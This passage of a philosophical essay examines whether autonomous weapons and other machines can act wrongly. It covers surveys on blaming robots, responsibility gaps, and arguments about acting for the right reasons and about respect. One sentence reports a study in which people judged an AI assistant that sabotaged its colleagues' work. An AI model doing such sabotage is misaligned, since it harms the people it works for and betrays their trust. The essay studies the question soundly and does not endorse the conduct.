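Participants judged the action wrong when Jarvis knew and not wrong when Jarvis did not, and on average it made almost no difference whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company. They also blamed Jarvis more when Jarvis knew, but they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company, especially when people had fallen ill. Oddly, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a responsible human once there are real victims. This drop in blame was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, and only just (p = 0.047), with about 43 people reading each version, so it needs further testing.

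The results fit the view that an action can be as wrong when a robot does it as when a human does, even though the robot is less to blame. But they fit badly with the argument from excuse, on which what happens to the victim can make an act wrong. Whether anyone fell ill barely affected the wrongness ratings, and unforeseen pollution scored below the middle of the scale even when it made many people ill. If people judge weapons the same way, they may not think it wrong for a weapon to kill a farmer it has misclassified, since it did not "know" he was a farmer. They might judge a soldier who made the same mistake just as leniently.

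The wording of the story and the questions may also have affected the answers. Calling the robot Jarvis and "he" invites readers to imagine a person, and the question "How wrong was the action of Jarvis?" presupposes that the action can be wrong. Participants who thought that a robot cannot do wrong could choose only 1, "not at all", the same answer as someone who thought the robot acted well. Stuart and Kneer did not check whether participants were using "wrong" loosely, though they did check this for "knew" by offering "knew" in quotation marks and "had information" as alternatives. Participants did not prefer these alternatives for the robot any more than for the human.

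### Drones, dilemmas and mock juries

Other experiments give mixed results. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarises work by Malle and others in which far fewer people thought it wrong for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four than for a human. It also reports a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which judgments of wrongness did not depend on the kind of agent. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) ran two experiments with 720 and 684 participants. People judged an unnamed chatbot that sabotaged its colleagues' work more harshly than a human assistant who did the same, but judged a named AI less harshly than a human with the same name. The researchers asked how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in general, which is closer to a measure of character than of the wrongness of the sabotage.

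*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Perhaps they thought that a pilot who launches is following orders, and did not extend that justification to a machine. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) asked participants in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, and found them quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible. That goes further than Floridi and Sanders, who would call the weapon only accountable. In the published version, Kneer and Christen describe the earlier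 evidence on blaming machines as mixed and apparently very dependent on context.

Surveys about banning such weapons don't fill the gap, because their questions are usually about people's decisions. The nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for example, asked whether using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Someone can agree that it is and still think the weapon itself does nothing wrong.

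These studies count most against the claim that calling a machine's act "wrong" misuses the word, as calling a number heavy would. Large numbers of competent speakers make such judgments, and their judgments vary sensibly, for example with the information the machine had. But people can share a concept and apply it wrongly, as most people did for centuries when they called whales fish. Stuart and Kneer accept that their participants may be mistaken about what machines can be blamed for. They think the judgments are still worth studying, partly because widespread blame can acquire moral and legal significance even if it rests on a mistake.

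A recent experiment shows how that could affect victims. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a loss of data. About 36 per cent assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told all the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim, rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the system, in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. The study was about legal fault and did not involve weapons, but a similar shift after an autonomous attack could mean blaming the farmer for carrying a rifle.

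## The view that only the people who deploy a machine can act rightly or wrongly

Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and many philosophers think something similar about moral wrongdoing. They hold that an autonomous weapon that kills the man with his hands up has done nothing right or wrong, because its behaviour is not action in the moral sense. In their view, only the people who designed the weapon, approved it and sent it to that wall have acted. The military ethicist George Lucas argued similarly in 2013 that machines can malfunction but cannot commit crimes.

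### What an action requires

Someone who sneezes and startles a horse has not acted, although the sneeze had an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard explanation of the difference: actions are intentional, and they are intentional because the agent's own mental states cause them. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, turns this into five conditions that behaviour must meet before anyone can judge it morally as an action:

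1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. Something outward happens, such as a movement of the body.
3. The mental states cause the outward event.
4. The event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. When the weapon fires, changes in its circuits move the gun and a man dies. But she thinks the weapon fails the first condition because it has no intending to act, even if we stretch the word "mental" to cover the states of a circuit. She imagines two men who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. For Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

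Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some people reply that neural networks are unpredictable too, and might be free in the same way. She answers that we cannot know whether they are free in this way. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents. Many philosophers also deny that freedom requires unpredictability.

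Himma contrasts a tree, which grows leaves without acting, with a dog, which acts but cannot deliberate about reasons. In his view, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, which a man who has been drugged into an uncontrollable rage cannot do. It must also know right from wrong, which requires having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as not harming people, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks all of this presupposes consciousness, partly because it seems irrational to praise or punish a being that cannot feel pride or shame.

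Defenders of this view can accept that machines act. A dog that bites a postman has done something, but few people think it has violated a duty. A weapon's shot could be an act in the same limited sense without being right or wrong.

The requirement of consciousness is more controversial. The philosopher Jen Semler, in a paper summarised in MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, argues that an unconscious being could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. If she is right, nobody can rule out machine wrongdoing in principle. But a classifier that sorts uniforms from jackets and a governor that compares numbers with a threshold have none of these capacities.

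Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, proposes the separate term "functional doings" for what robots do. Two robots could lift a piano onto a truck together, each adjusting to the other, much as two removal men would. But people programmed that goal into them, and any goals the robots select for themselves are only means to it. The robots can succeed or fail at the task only in the way a car's brakes can.

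Miller also argues that robots, at least existing ones and their near successors, cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence or act for the sake of a moral principle. The claim about recognition may be the weaker of the two, since language models now apply moral words quite competently. His claim that robots care about nothing, including themselves, is more convincing, where caring means a mix of moral belief, intention and emotion that moves someone to act. Yet it isn't obvious that duties depend on caring, since a hired killer who cares about none of his victims still has a duty not to shoot them.

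### What should the avalanche do?

Engineers and philosophers constantly say that a machine "should" do this or that, and anyone who denies that machines have duties has to explain such talk. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who object that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, face the problem when they discuss a driverless car in a moral dilemma. They concede in a note that asking what the car should do may seem as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They go on talking this way because it is simpler and, they think, coherent, but they suggest two more precise questions:

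- Which movement of the car would have the morally better outcome?
- What should the programmers have designed the car to do in such a case?

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the man by the wall raises his hands but is hiding a grenade that he will use to kill three people. If "the weapon should hold its fire" means that holding fire has the better outcome, the sentence is false. If it means that the designers should have built the weapon to spare people who raise their hands, it may well be true, because a weapon built to treat every surrender as suspect would kill many people who meant to surrender. The paraphrases are an improvement because the everyday sentence could have either meaning.

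Both paraphrases lose something, however. The question about outcomes applies equally to avalanches, since it would be better if the snow missed the village, but it leaves out duties. Shooting a prisoner might have the better outcome if it freed his guards to save a village, and most people would still say that nobody may shoot him. The question about design covers only the duties of the programmers, who did their work months earlier and had to plan for thousands of cases at once. It omits the commander, who may have been wrong to send even a well-designed weapon to that wall. Neither paraphrase lets us say that something violated a duty to hold its fire when the gun fired. Defenders of the view accept this loss because they think there was nothing there to have the duty.

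The comparison with an avalanche can also make people seem less involved than they are. Ski patrols set off small avalanches with explosives to prevent large ones. If one of these buries a skier, people ask what the patrol did rather than blame the snow. Johnson makes the same point with a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under her weight.

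For this reason, Johnson rejects the idea that morality concerns only the people who use a machine. She calls computers "moral entities" and wants us to evaluate the designer, the user and the artefact together. In her view, treating the computer as either an independent moral agent or a neutral object hides the people behind it. Her position is compatible with thinking that only people have duties, because we can call the mine a terrible thing to leave in a field without accusing it of wrongdoing.

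### Sparrow's surrendering column

If only people can do wrong, we should be able to say which people did wrong when a machine does something terrible. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that we often won't be able to if the weapon is sufficiently autonomous. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine made no targeting error and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wanted revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility.

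The first is the programmer, who would be responsible if negligent. But a careful programmer may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers take on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

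Armed forces prefer to hold the commander who sent the aircraft responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may go astray, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees with this reasoning for existing weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and he thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choice.

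As for the machine itself, Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment must involve suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or give it electric shocks, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person whose death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to fight in a soldier's place.

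The philosopher Andreas Matthias had called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their families cannot learn who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for them, but he objects to a weapon that *typically* makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

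Sparrow and the defenders of the deployers-only view agree that the machine is not to blame, but they disagree about whether its autonomy can relieve people of responsibility. Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. If the aircraft is no more an agent than a landmine is, this assumption does not apply to it, and it is a mistake to call its bombing "deliberate" or attribute it to revenge.

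*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017) presents this objection as a dilemma. Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them, which Robillard considers incoherent. He argues that the weapon is either a genuine agent, which bears responsibility and also has rights or interests, or a social institution in physical form. An institution in this sense is something like a set of rules that many people wrote and agreed to follow, except that the weapon's rules run on a computer inside a missile. If the weapon goes wrong, we face the familiar problem of dividing responsibility among many contributors. In a blog post based on the paper, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

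The dilemma overlooks agents that can make decisions without being fully responsible for them. Children and dogs seem to be such agents, and Sparrow himself compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle is autonomous enough that the commander does not control what the child does, but not autonomous enough to be responsible for it. Robillard could still be right that present weapons do not belong in this middle category, but he would have to show this by examining the weapons.

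### Child soldiers and bridges

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that there is a middle region but deny that it helps Sparrow. One of their examples is James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. They say that nobody was fully morally responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. Child soldiers are different because adults arm them. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and forced them to fight, and Kony and his lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, like handing a learner the car keys and staying at home. Simpson and Müller conclude that people who deploy nearly autonomous robots are likewise responsible for the robots' unjust killings.

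This argument is convincing about reckless deployers but less helpful with careful ones, who have tested a weapon thoroughly and have good evidence that it is competent. For careful deployers, Simpson and Müller use a comparison with engineering instead of one with children.

Every engineered system has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have. Take a bridge that must carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for a hundred years, in temperatures from −20 to +50 °C. If it collapses under a 7-ton lorry whose driver ignored the sign, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector is too. But suppose a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away and people die. A stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere, so nobody was required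 to build one, and nobody is to blame for the deaths.

For weapons, this gives everyone involved a duty. Public authorities must set the level and license only weapons that meet it, engineers must build weapons to that level, and commanders must use them only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone fulfils them, there may still be some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore replace Sparrow's responsibility gap with a "blameworthiness gap", which they regard as an ordinary feature of technology.

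### Why one death may be nobody's fault

With some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of Mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose that at most 1 patient in 1,000 ought to have them. If one patient, Andy, hallucinates, we can tell whether the drug is within that limit only by counting how many people took it and how many of them hallucinated. If the rate is acceptable, the company is not to blame, though it may owe Andy compensation because it sold a product that it knew could harm people.

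They suggest that a weapon might likewise meet its limit while attacking one noncombatant for every hundred combatants. If we treat this as a 1 per cent risk in each attack, and the attacks are independent, the weapon has about an 18 per cent chance of killing at least one noncombatant in its first 20 attacks. A single death in 20 attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the weapon exceeds its limit. Over 1,000 attacks, a weapon that met the limit would be expected to kill about ten noncombatants, and the chance of it killing 25 or more would be less than one in 10,000. If 25 were killed, investigators should suspect that the weapon never met the limit.

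The man who dies with his hands up could be one of the deaths that the limit allows. His killing would look like a crime, and would be one if a soldier did it knowingly, but the people who sent the weapon might have done everything they were morally required to do. But an officer who ignored a warning light is to blame for the death that followed, however good the weapon's yearly figures are. Those figures are also hard to collect in war, as the count of drone deaths in Pakistan showed.

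Allowing any such deaths may seem outrageous, because the civilians never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the weapon, while the army that uses it keeps its own soldiers safe. To show when such a risk is fair, Simpson and Müller compare policies for a population of 20 million. One comparison comes from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
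|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as they were before. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons can resemble G. They require that the weapons put enemy civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both requirements, most easily underwater, in space or in air combat, where there are few civilians. They favour regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them.

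Simpson and Müller's argument depends heavily on comparing the weapon with human soldiers fighting the same war. But a government that can fight without losing soldiers may start wars it would otherwise have avoided. Without the weapon, civilians in such a war would have had peace, so their position is more like that of the unlucky million under policy F. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that making war too easy is a serious worry, and they say that meeting their two conditions does not settle whether using the weapons is permissible overall.

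### A weapon that keeps learning

The deployers-only view is hardest to accept when the deployers were careful and the machine changed after they deployed it. Suppose an army has approved a weapon that keeps adjusting its classifier during missions. The weapon encounters several fighters who raise their arms and then throw grenades, and it starts to classify raised arms as a sign of attack. An hour later, the man by the wall raises his hands to surrender, and the weapon shoots him.

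Johnson discusses a program that breaks into computers across the internet and learns the best method for each type, so that its designer no longer knows exactly how it works. She thinks the learning makes no difference, because the designer and user took a risk, and they and the program "acted as one". Her argument connects the designer and user to the death but does not show that they did wrong, since bridge builders also take risks without necessarily doing wrong.

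The army may not have taken all reasonable care. It tested the weapon before the mission, but the weapon had changed somewhat by the time it fired, so nobody knew its error rate. Reasonable care might have required engineers to switch off the learning in the field, or to test the weapon again after each change. If so, someone was at fault, and the machine's ability to learn did not create a gap in responsibility.

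But if the engineers tested the learning itself in thousands of simulated missions, never saw anything like this happen, and found the weapon safer for everyone than infantry, then sending it was permissible on the evidence. It may still have been wrong on the facts, if some other choice would have spared the man without causing more harm. So a person can have acted wrongly even if nobody is to blame. The commander is in the same position as the frightened resident who shot the killer's twin.

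Now suppose that infantry would have killed five innocent people, that every other option was even worse, and that nobody could recall the weapon after launch. Then the commander did the right thing even when judged by the facts. Although a man died with his hands up, no human did anything wrong by either standard. Anyone certain that there was a wrong act would have to say it was the machine's shot.

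Simpson and Müller can offer something short of that. They borrow a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson: we *infringe* a right whenever we fail to give people what they have a claim to, but *violate* it only if we also ought not to have done so. The commander infringed the man's right without violating it. The man's family therefore has a claim to compensation, as the workman's would in the trolley case, although nobody did wrong. On the deployers-only view, saying that the weapon should not have fired can mean only that it would have been better if it had not, or that engineers should now change it. These claims seem to cover most of what people would want to say about the shot, though not the accusation that the weapon murdered him.

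### Whether a state can do wrong when no individual does

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that states and other formal organisations, as well as individuals, can have duties and deserve blame. Such organisations can gather information, reach decisions that some of their members oppose, carry them out, and review the results. She points out that only an organised group can wage war. If each engineer and officer did a small job properly, but the government approved the weapon under a standard that was far too lax, the state may have acted wrongly even though it is hard to find an individual who did.

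Miller disagrees. He analyses what organisations do as many individuals acting towards a shared end, and he doubts that a nation performs actions of its own. For the lax standard, he would have to look for officials who contributed to it. He may be able to find them, but each official's contribution could be very small.

Erskine's position is also a problem for Himma's. A state is not itself conscious, so if states can have duties, consciousness is not necessary for having them. Himma could reply that a state is made up of conscious people, while a weapon is not. Erskine does not think any existing machine has duties. She says a machine would need "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise its own programming and to act on reasons of its own. The weapon that learned to treat raised arms as a threat revised its classifier, but it did not consider whether it had a good reason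 to shoot. Erskine adds that a machine with reflexive autonomy could also choose to break the rules of war, so engineers who want a weapon to be both fully autonomous and reliably ethical may have an incoherent goal.

Her immediate worry is that people will treat machines as responsible long before they are. She recounts the test of a mine-clearing robot, modelled on a stick insect, that lost a leg with each mine and kept crawling until it had only one left. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. If people can see suffering in such a simple device, they may also see authority in a targeting system. People tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, and the engineer Mary Cummings warns that this can act as a "moral buffer" between them and what they do. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can find and track a target by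 itself, but it will not fire until an operator enters a password and gives a manual command. An operator who approves every target the gun proposes may come to feel that the gun is making the decisions, although on the deployers-only view the operator is still making all of them.

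## The view that a killing's rightness depends on who kills and for what reasons

Suppose the man by the wall is firing his rifle, so he is liable to be attacked, and nobody else is nearby. An autonomous weapon identifies him correctly and kills him. If only the people who sent the weapon can act rightly or wrongly, it is hard to see what they did wrong, since a soldier could permissibly have fired the same shot. Some philosophers reject this comparison because they think a killing's rightness depends partly on who kills and why. On their view, it can be wrong to send a machine even if it never hits the wrong person.

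Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two arguments of this kind, both meant to hold even if the engineering improves. The first is that machines cannot make moral judgments, because nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules. The second is that even a machine that always chose correctly would not choose for the right reasons.

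### Can anyone write moral judgment down?

Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, sets out the first argument as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

To support the second premise, Purves and his co-authors draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Suppose a weapon's code forbids shooting anyone whose hands are up. The programmers add an exception for a man holding a grenade, then another for a man holding up a grenade with the pin in to show that he is surrendering it. If McDowell is right, they will never finish adding exceptions,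 although a decent soldier can judge such cases without a list. Even philosophers who favor rules tend to accept part of this. Brad Hooker, who thinks that right acts are those permitted by the best set of rules, says it can take imagination and judgment to see whether a rule applies.

The first premise is weaker. Danaher points out that a programmer can give a machine a large set of sample cases and let it work out principles that nobody has stated. Purves and colleagues cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that any system of formal rules could reproduce what people know tacitly. A neural network does run on formal rules, but they are rules for arithmetic rather than moral principles. McDowell's argument is about lists of moral principles, so it does not show that no computation could produce good moral judgment. An argument that did show this might count against human brains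 too.

Purves and colleagues admit that they could be wrong about codifiability, but hold that if they are right, their claim applies to every future machine. They had in mind narrow weapons systems that could not play chess or *Jeopardy!*, diagnose an illness from its symptoms or pass for human in conversation. AI systems now do all of these things. A language model can read about the man with the grenade and explain why he is probably surrendering, though nobody gave it a rule about grenade pins.

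This is considerable evidence against the codifiability argument, and two of its proponents had doubts early on. In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves wrote that advances in machine learning "have rendered moot these concerns about machine 'understanding'". In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the chair of a 2014 commission on drones recalls that the commission concluded nobody could then program weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, and asks whether advanced AI could now learn to apply moral constraints. However, explaining a written case is easier than recognising the same case through a dusty camera, and the abilities of language models don't improve a weapon that consists of a fixed classifier and a governor like Arkin's.

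The argument about reasons is much less affected. A language model can give the right verdict and justify it well, but the justification may not be what produced the verdict. Even if it was, the model may not have acted for that reason in the way a soldier holds fire because the man has given up. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. A machine that did this well would be harder to dismiss, though Arkin's "guilt" variable shows that a program can change its conduct after a mistake without understanding why the mistake was wrong.

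### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Purves and colleagues consider one account on which acting for a reason means acting on a desire and a belief, and another on which it means taking some fact to count in favour of the act. They think machines have neither kind of attitude. So on their view, a weapon that holds fire because it has labelled someone a "child" still does not act for the reason that she is a child.

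To show why a killer's reasons matter, Purves and his co-authors describe a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When an army made up mostly of those people invades his country, he enlists and kills many of them. He fights for a just cause and obeys the rules of war, but he kills out of hatred. Most people find something deeply wrong here, and Purves and his co-authors think this is because soldiers ought to act with the right intention, a requirement they trace to Augustine and Aquinas.

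A machine does not hate anyone, however, so Purves and his co-authors add a second case, a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in killing but does not count harm to others as a reason against an act. He too kills only lawful targets, because those are his orders. They think we should be reluctant to send him if we could send a soldier who understood what was at stake, and that a machine resembles him. They accept that some sociopaths will get into any army, since it is difficult to screen them out. But they see an important difference between foreseeing this and adopting a policy of fighting wars with large numbers of sociopaths.

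The comparison may depend on a worry that the example is supposed to exclude. A real sociopath with a rifle is dangerous because he might behave very differently once nobody is watching. Readers are told that this one always obeys the rules, but they may still feel uneasy about him. If they are uneasy about what he might do next, that gives them no reason to object to a machine known to be reliable.

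The argument can also favour machines. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that if a machine cannot act for the right reasons, it cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, goes further, preferring machines that cannot act for the wrong reason to soldiers who are merely likely to act for the right one. That ranking is questionable because it treats the absence of bad motives as more important than the presence of good ones. One might reasonably prefer an army of mostly decent people to an army of machines with no motives.

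### Moral worth and permissibility

Many philosophers would say that the racist soldier's shots are permissible and that the fault is in him. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. T. M. Scanlon argued similarly that people deciding what they may do should look at the reasons for and against the act, not at their own motives. He allowed that intentions can matter indirectly, for example because they help predict what someone will do next.

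On this view, which Ross also held about motives, a bad reason deprives an act of moral worth without making it impermissible. The second argument then supports a much weaker conclusion. According to a note in the 2015 paper, the argument can be recast as a complaint that autonomous weapons cannot perform morally worthy actions. But a rifle cannot perform them either, and nobody objects to rifles on that ground. The complaint works only if the weapon has also taken over a decision that someone ought to make for good reasons.

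Purves and his co-authors do make the stronger claim that acting rightly requires the right intention. One objection is that soldiers act in an official capacity, so their private motives are irrelevant. Purves and his co-authors answer that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she is on duty. This seems true, but we may care because we want to know whether to trust or admire her, not because her motive determines whether an arrest was permissible.

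Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes two traditions that disagree about this. In the agent-centred tradition, which goes back to Aquinas, whether a killing is permissible depends on the killer's intentions, while in the target-centred tradition it depends on whether the person attacked is liable. Someone in the target-centred tradition can agree that the weapon has no reasons and still see nothing wrong with its shooting the firing man.

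### Landmines that choose their victims

One objection to autonomous weapons is that they choose whom to kill without the right reasons. This objection seems to imply that an ordinary landmine, which explodes under soldiers and children alike, is preferable to one with sensors that make it explode only under enemy soldiers. The ordinary mine chooses nobody, so the objection does not seem to apply to it, whereas the mine with sensors selects its victims and does so for no moral reason.

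Purves and colleagues accept that the discriminating mine faces a serious objection that the crude one does not. They call this objection *pro tanto*, meaning that it always has some weight but can be outweighed. The crude mine faces a different objection, that it kills civilians, and in that respect the discriminating mine would be a moral improvement.

This reply avoids the absurd verdict, but it is still odd that a mine would acquire a moral defect by gaining the ability to spare a child. Neither mine kills its victim because someone considered him in particular. If that is what is wrong with the discriminating mine, the crude mine has the same defect.

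The reply also shows that Purves and his co-authors do not argue for an absolute prohibition. They think the objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons were significantly better than soldiers morally, for example because they made fewer mistakes. A soldier can make an empirical mistake, such as taking a camera for a gun; a moral mistake, such as thinking that a minor target justifies many civilian deaths; or a practical mistake, such as firing a moment too late. Purves and his co-authors expect machines to make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes.

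Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects an inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 selections, the soldier would choose 200 inappropriate targets and the machine 50. Few people would accept 150 more inappropriate targets to ensure that somebody had acted for the right reasons. If the difference were one or two in 1,000, the objection might be decisive, but Purves and his co-authors do not say how much weight to give it.

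Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to refute such objections by imagining an ideal war. Two nations agree to settle a dispute by sending only machines to fight in a zone without civilians, so nobody is hurt. Madock thinks this would clearly be permissible, although the machines would still lack reasons, respect and responsibility. But Purves and his co-authors object to machines making life-or-death decisions, and no machine makes one there. The example therefore does little to refute their objection, though it is a reason to state it carefully.

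### Respect for the enemy

Whether a killing is wrong may depend on how the killer relates to the victim. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow develops an idea from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must aim at them as subjects. Shooting a soldier because he is attacking you can meet this standard, but bombing his family to make him surrender cannot. Sparrow argues that when a machine picks the target, the relationship between persons seems to be missing, because in a sense nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die.

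Sparrow sees that this argument treats the machine as the killer. If the machine is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who launched it. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Someone who lays a mine cannot know either, because it is not yet determined who will step on it. If respect is possible in those cases, ignorance of the victim's identity does not rule it out here.

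He therefore falls back on the idea that what counts as respect is partly conventional. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no suffering, and societies differ on what counts as mutilation. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people, and he takes this to show that most people regard such killing as disrespectful. But people could be hostile because they expect the robots to malfunction. Sparrow also accepts that the revulsion might fade if autonomous weapons became familiar, as artillery and submarines did, and that the argument would then no longer hold.

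Jenkins and Purves replied that the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They suggested that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and machines could be expected to kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is compatible with respect. Sparrow answered in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) that some weapons are evil in themselves, and that using one is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". He does not think evil weapons are simply those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, since an army can fence and mark a minefield. Nor does he think they are simply those that cause the most suffering, since accepted weapons also cause terrible suffering.

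Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing. They say that poison gas and napalm are cruel to their victims, but autonomous weapons need not be. A man shot by a machine may die in the same way as a man shot by a soldier. Without cruelty, Sparrow's case depends largely on the convention, a weaker basis than the phrase "evil in themselves" suggests.

### What soldiers owe only to one another

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think Sparrow was right about disrespect but did not find its source. They begin with the moral equality of combatants, which Walzer defended, and explain it by a kind of hypothetical contract. In their view, we can understand soldiers' duties by modelling soldiers as if they had agreed to certain terms.

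Soldiers, on this account, are like people who live under a decent police force. You ordinarily have a claim against others not to be locked up. You cede part of that claim to the police, so an officer who arrests you by the proper procedure does not wrong you, even if you turn out to be innocent. Soldiers likewise cede their claim not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return they gain permission to attack those soldiers. They keep the claim against everyone else, so a civilian who shoots a law-abiding enemy soldier still wrongs him.

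On this account, soldiers cannot cede the claim to a machine. A permission leaves its holder to decide whether to use it, so only something that can have duties can hold one. An officer also cannot pass on his own permission, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her financial records may not send them to another firm. A soldier wounded by an enemy soldier has no grounds for resentment, but if a machine wounds him, he can reasonably resent the officer who sent it.

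Skerker and colleagues allow that a future machine might behave exactly as a responsible soldier would, but they deny that it could have duties, because it could not appreciate the value of a life. They think people learn that value by knowing that they will die and caring about their own projects, and then seeing that other people are in the same position. A sociopath at least values his own life, which gives him a better starting point than a machine. They also say that soldiers would be wronged by an army of trained dogs or children, or of sociopaths who enjoyed killing.

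A soldier's permission to kill depends on whether he can act for moral reasons, not on whether he does. So a racist soldier who could respond to those reasons, but doesn't, may keep his permission. This answers the objection that machines also lack bad motives, since a soldier with bad motives can still be a party to the contract.

The contract is easier to doubt. Skerker and colleagues say that its terms benefit soldiers on both sides because they permit necessary attacks and forbid gratuitous ones. But if machines were better than frightened young soldiers at recognising surrender, both sides' soldiers might benefit from letting machines take part, so it is unclear why the imaginary agreement should exclude them. McMahan, who rejects the equality of combatants, holds that a man is liable because of what he has done. On this view liability requires no agreement, so it may not matter to whom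 he ceded anything.

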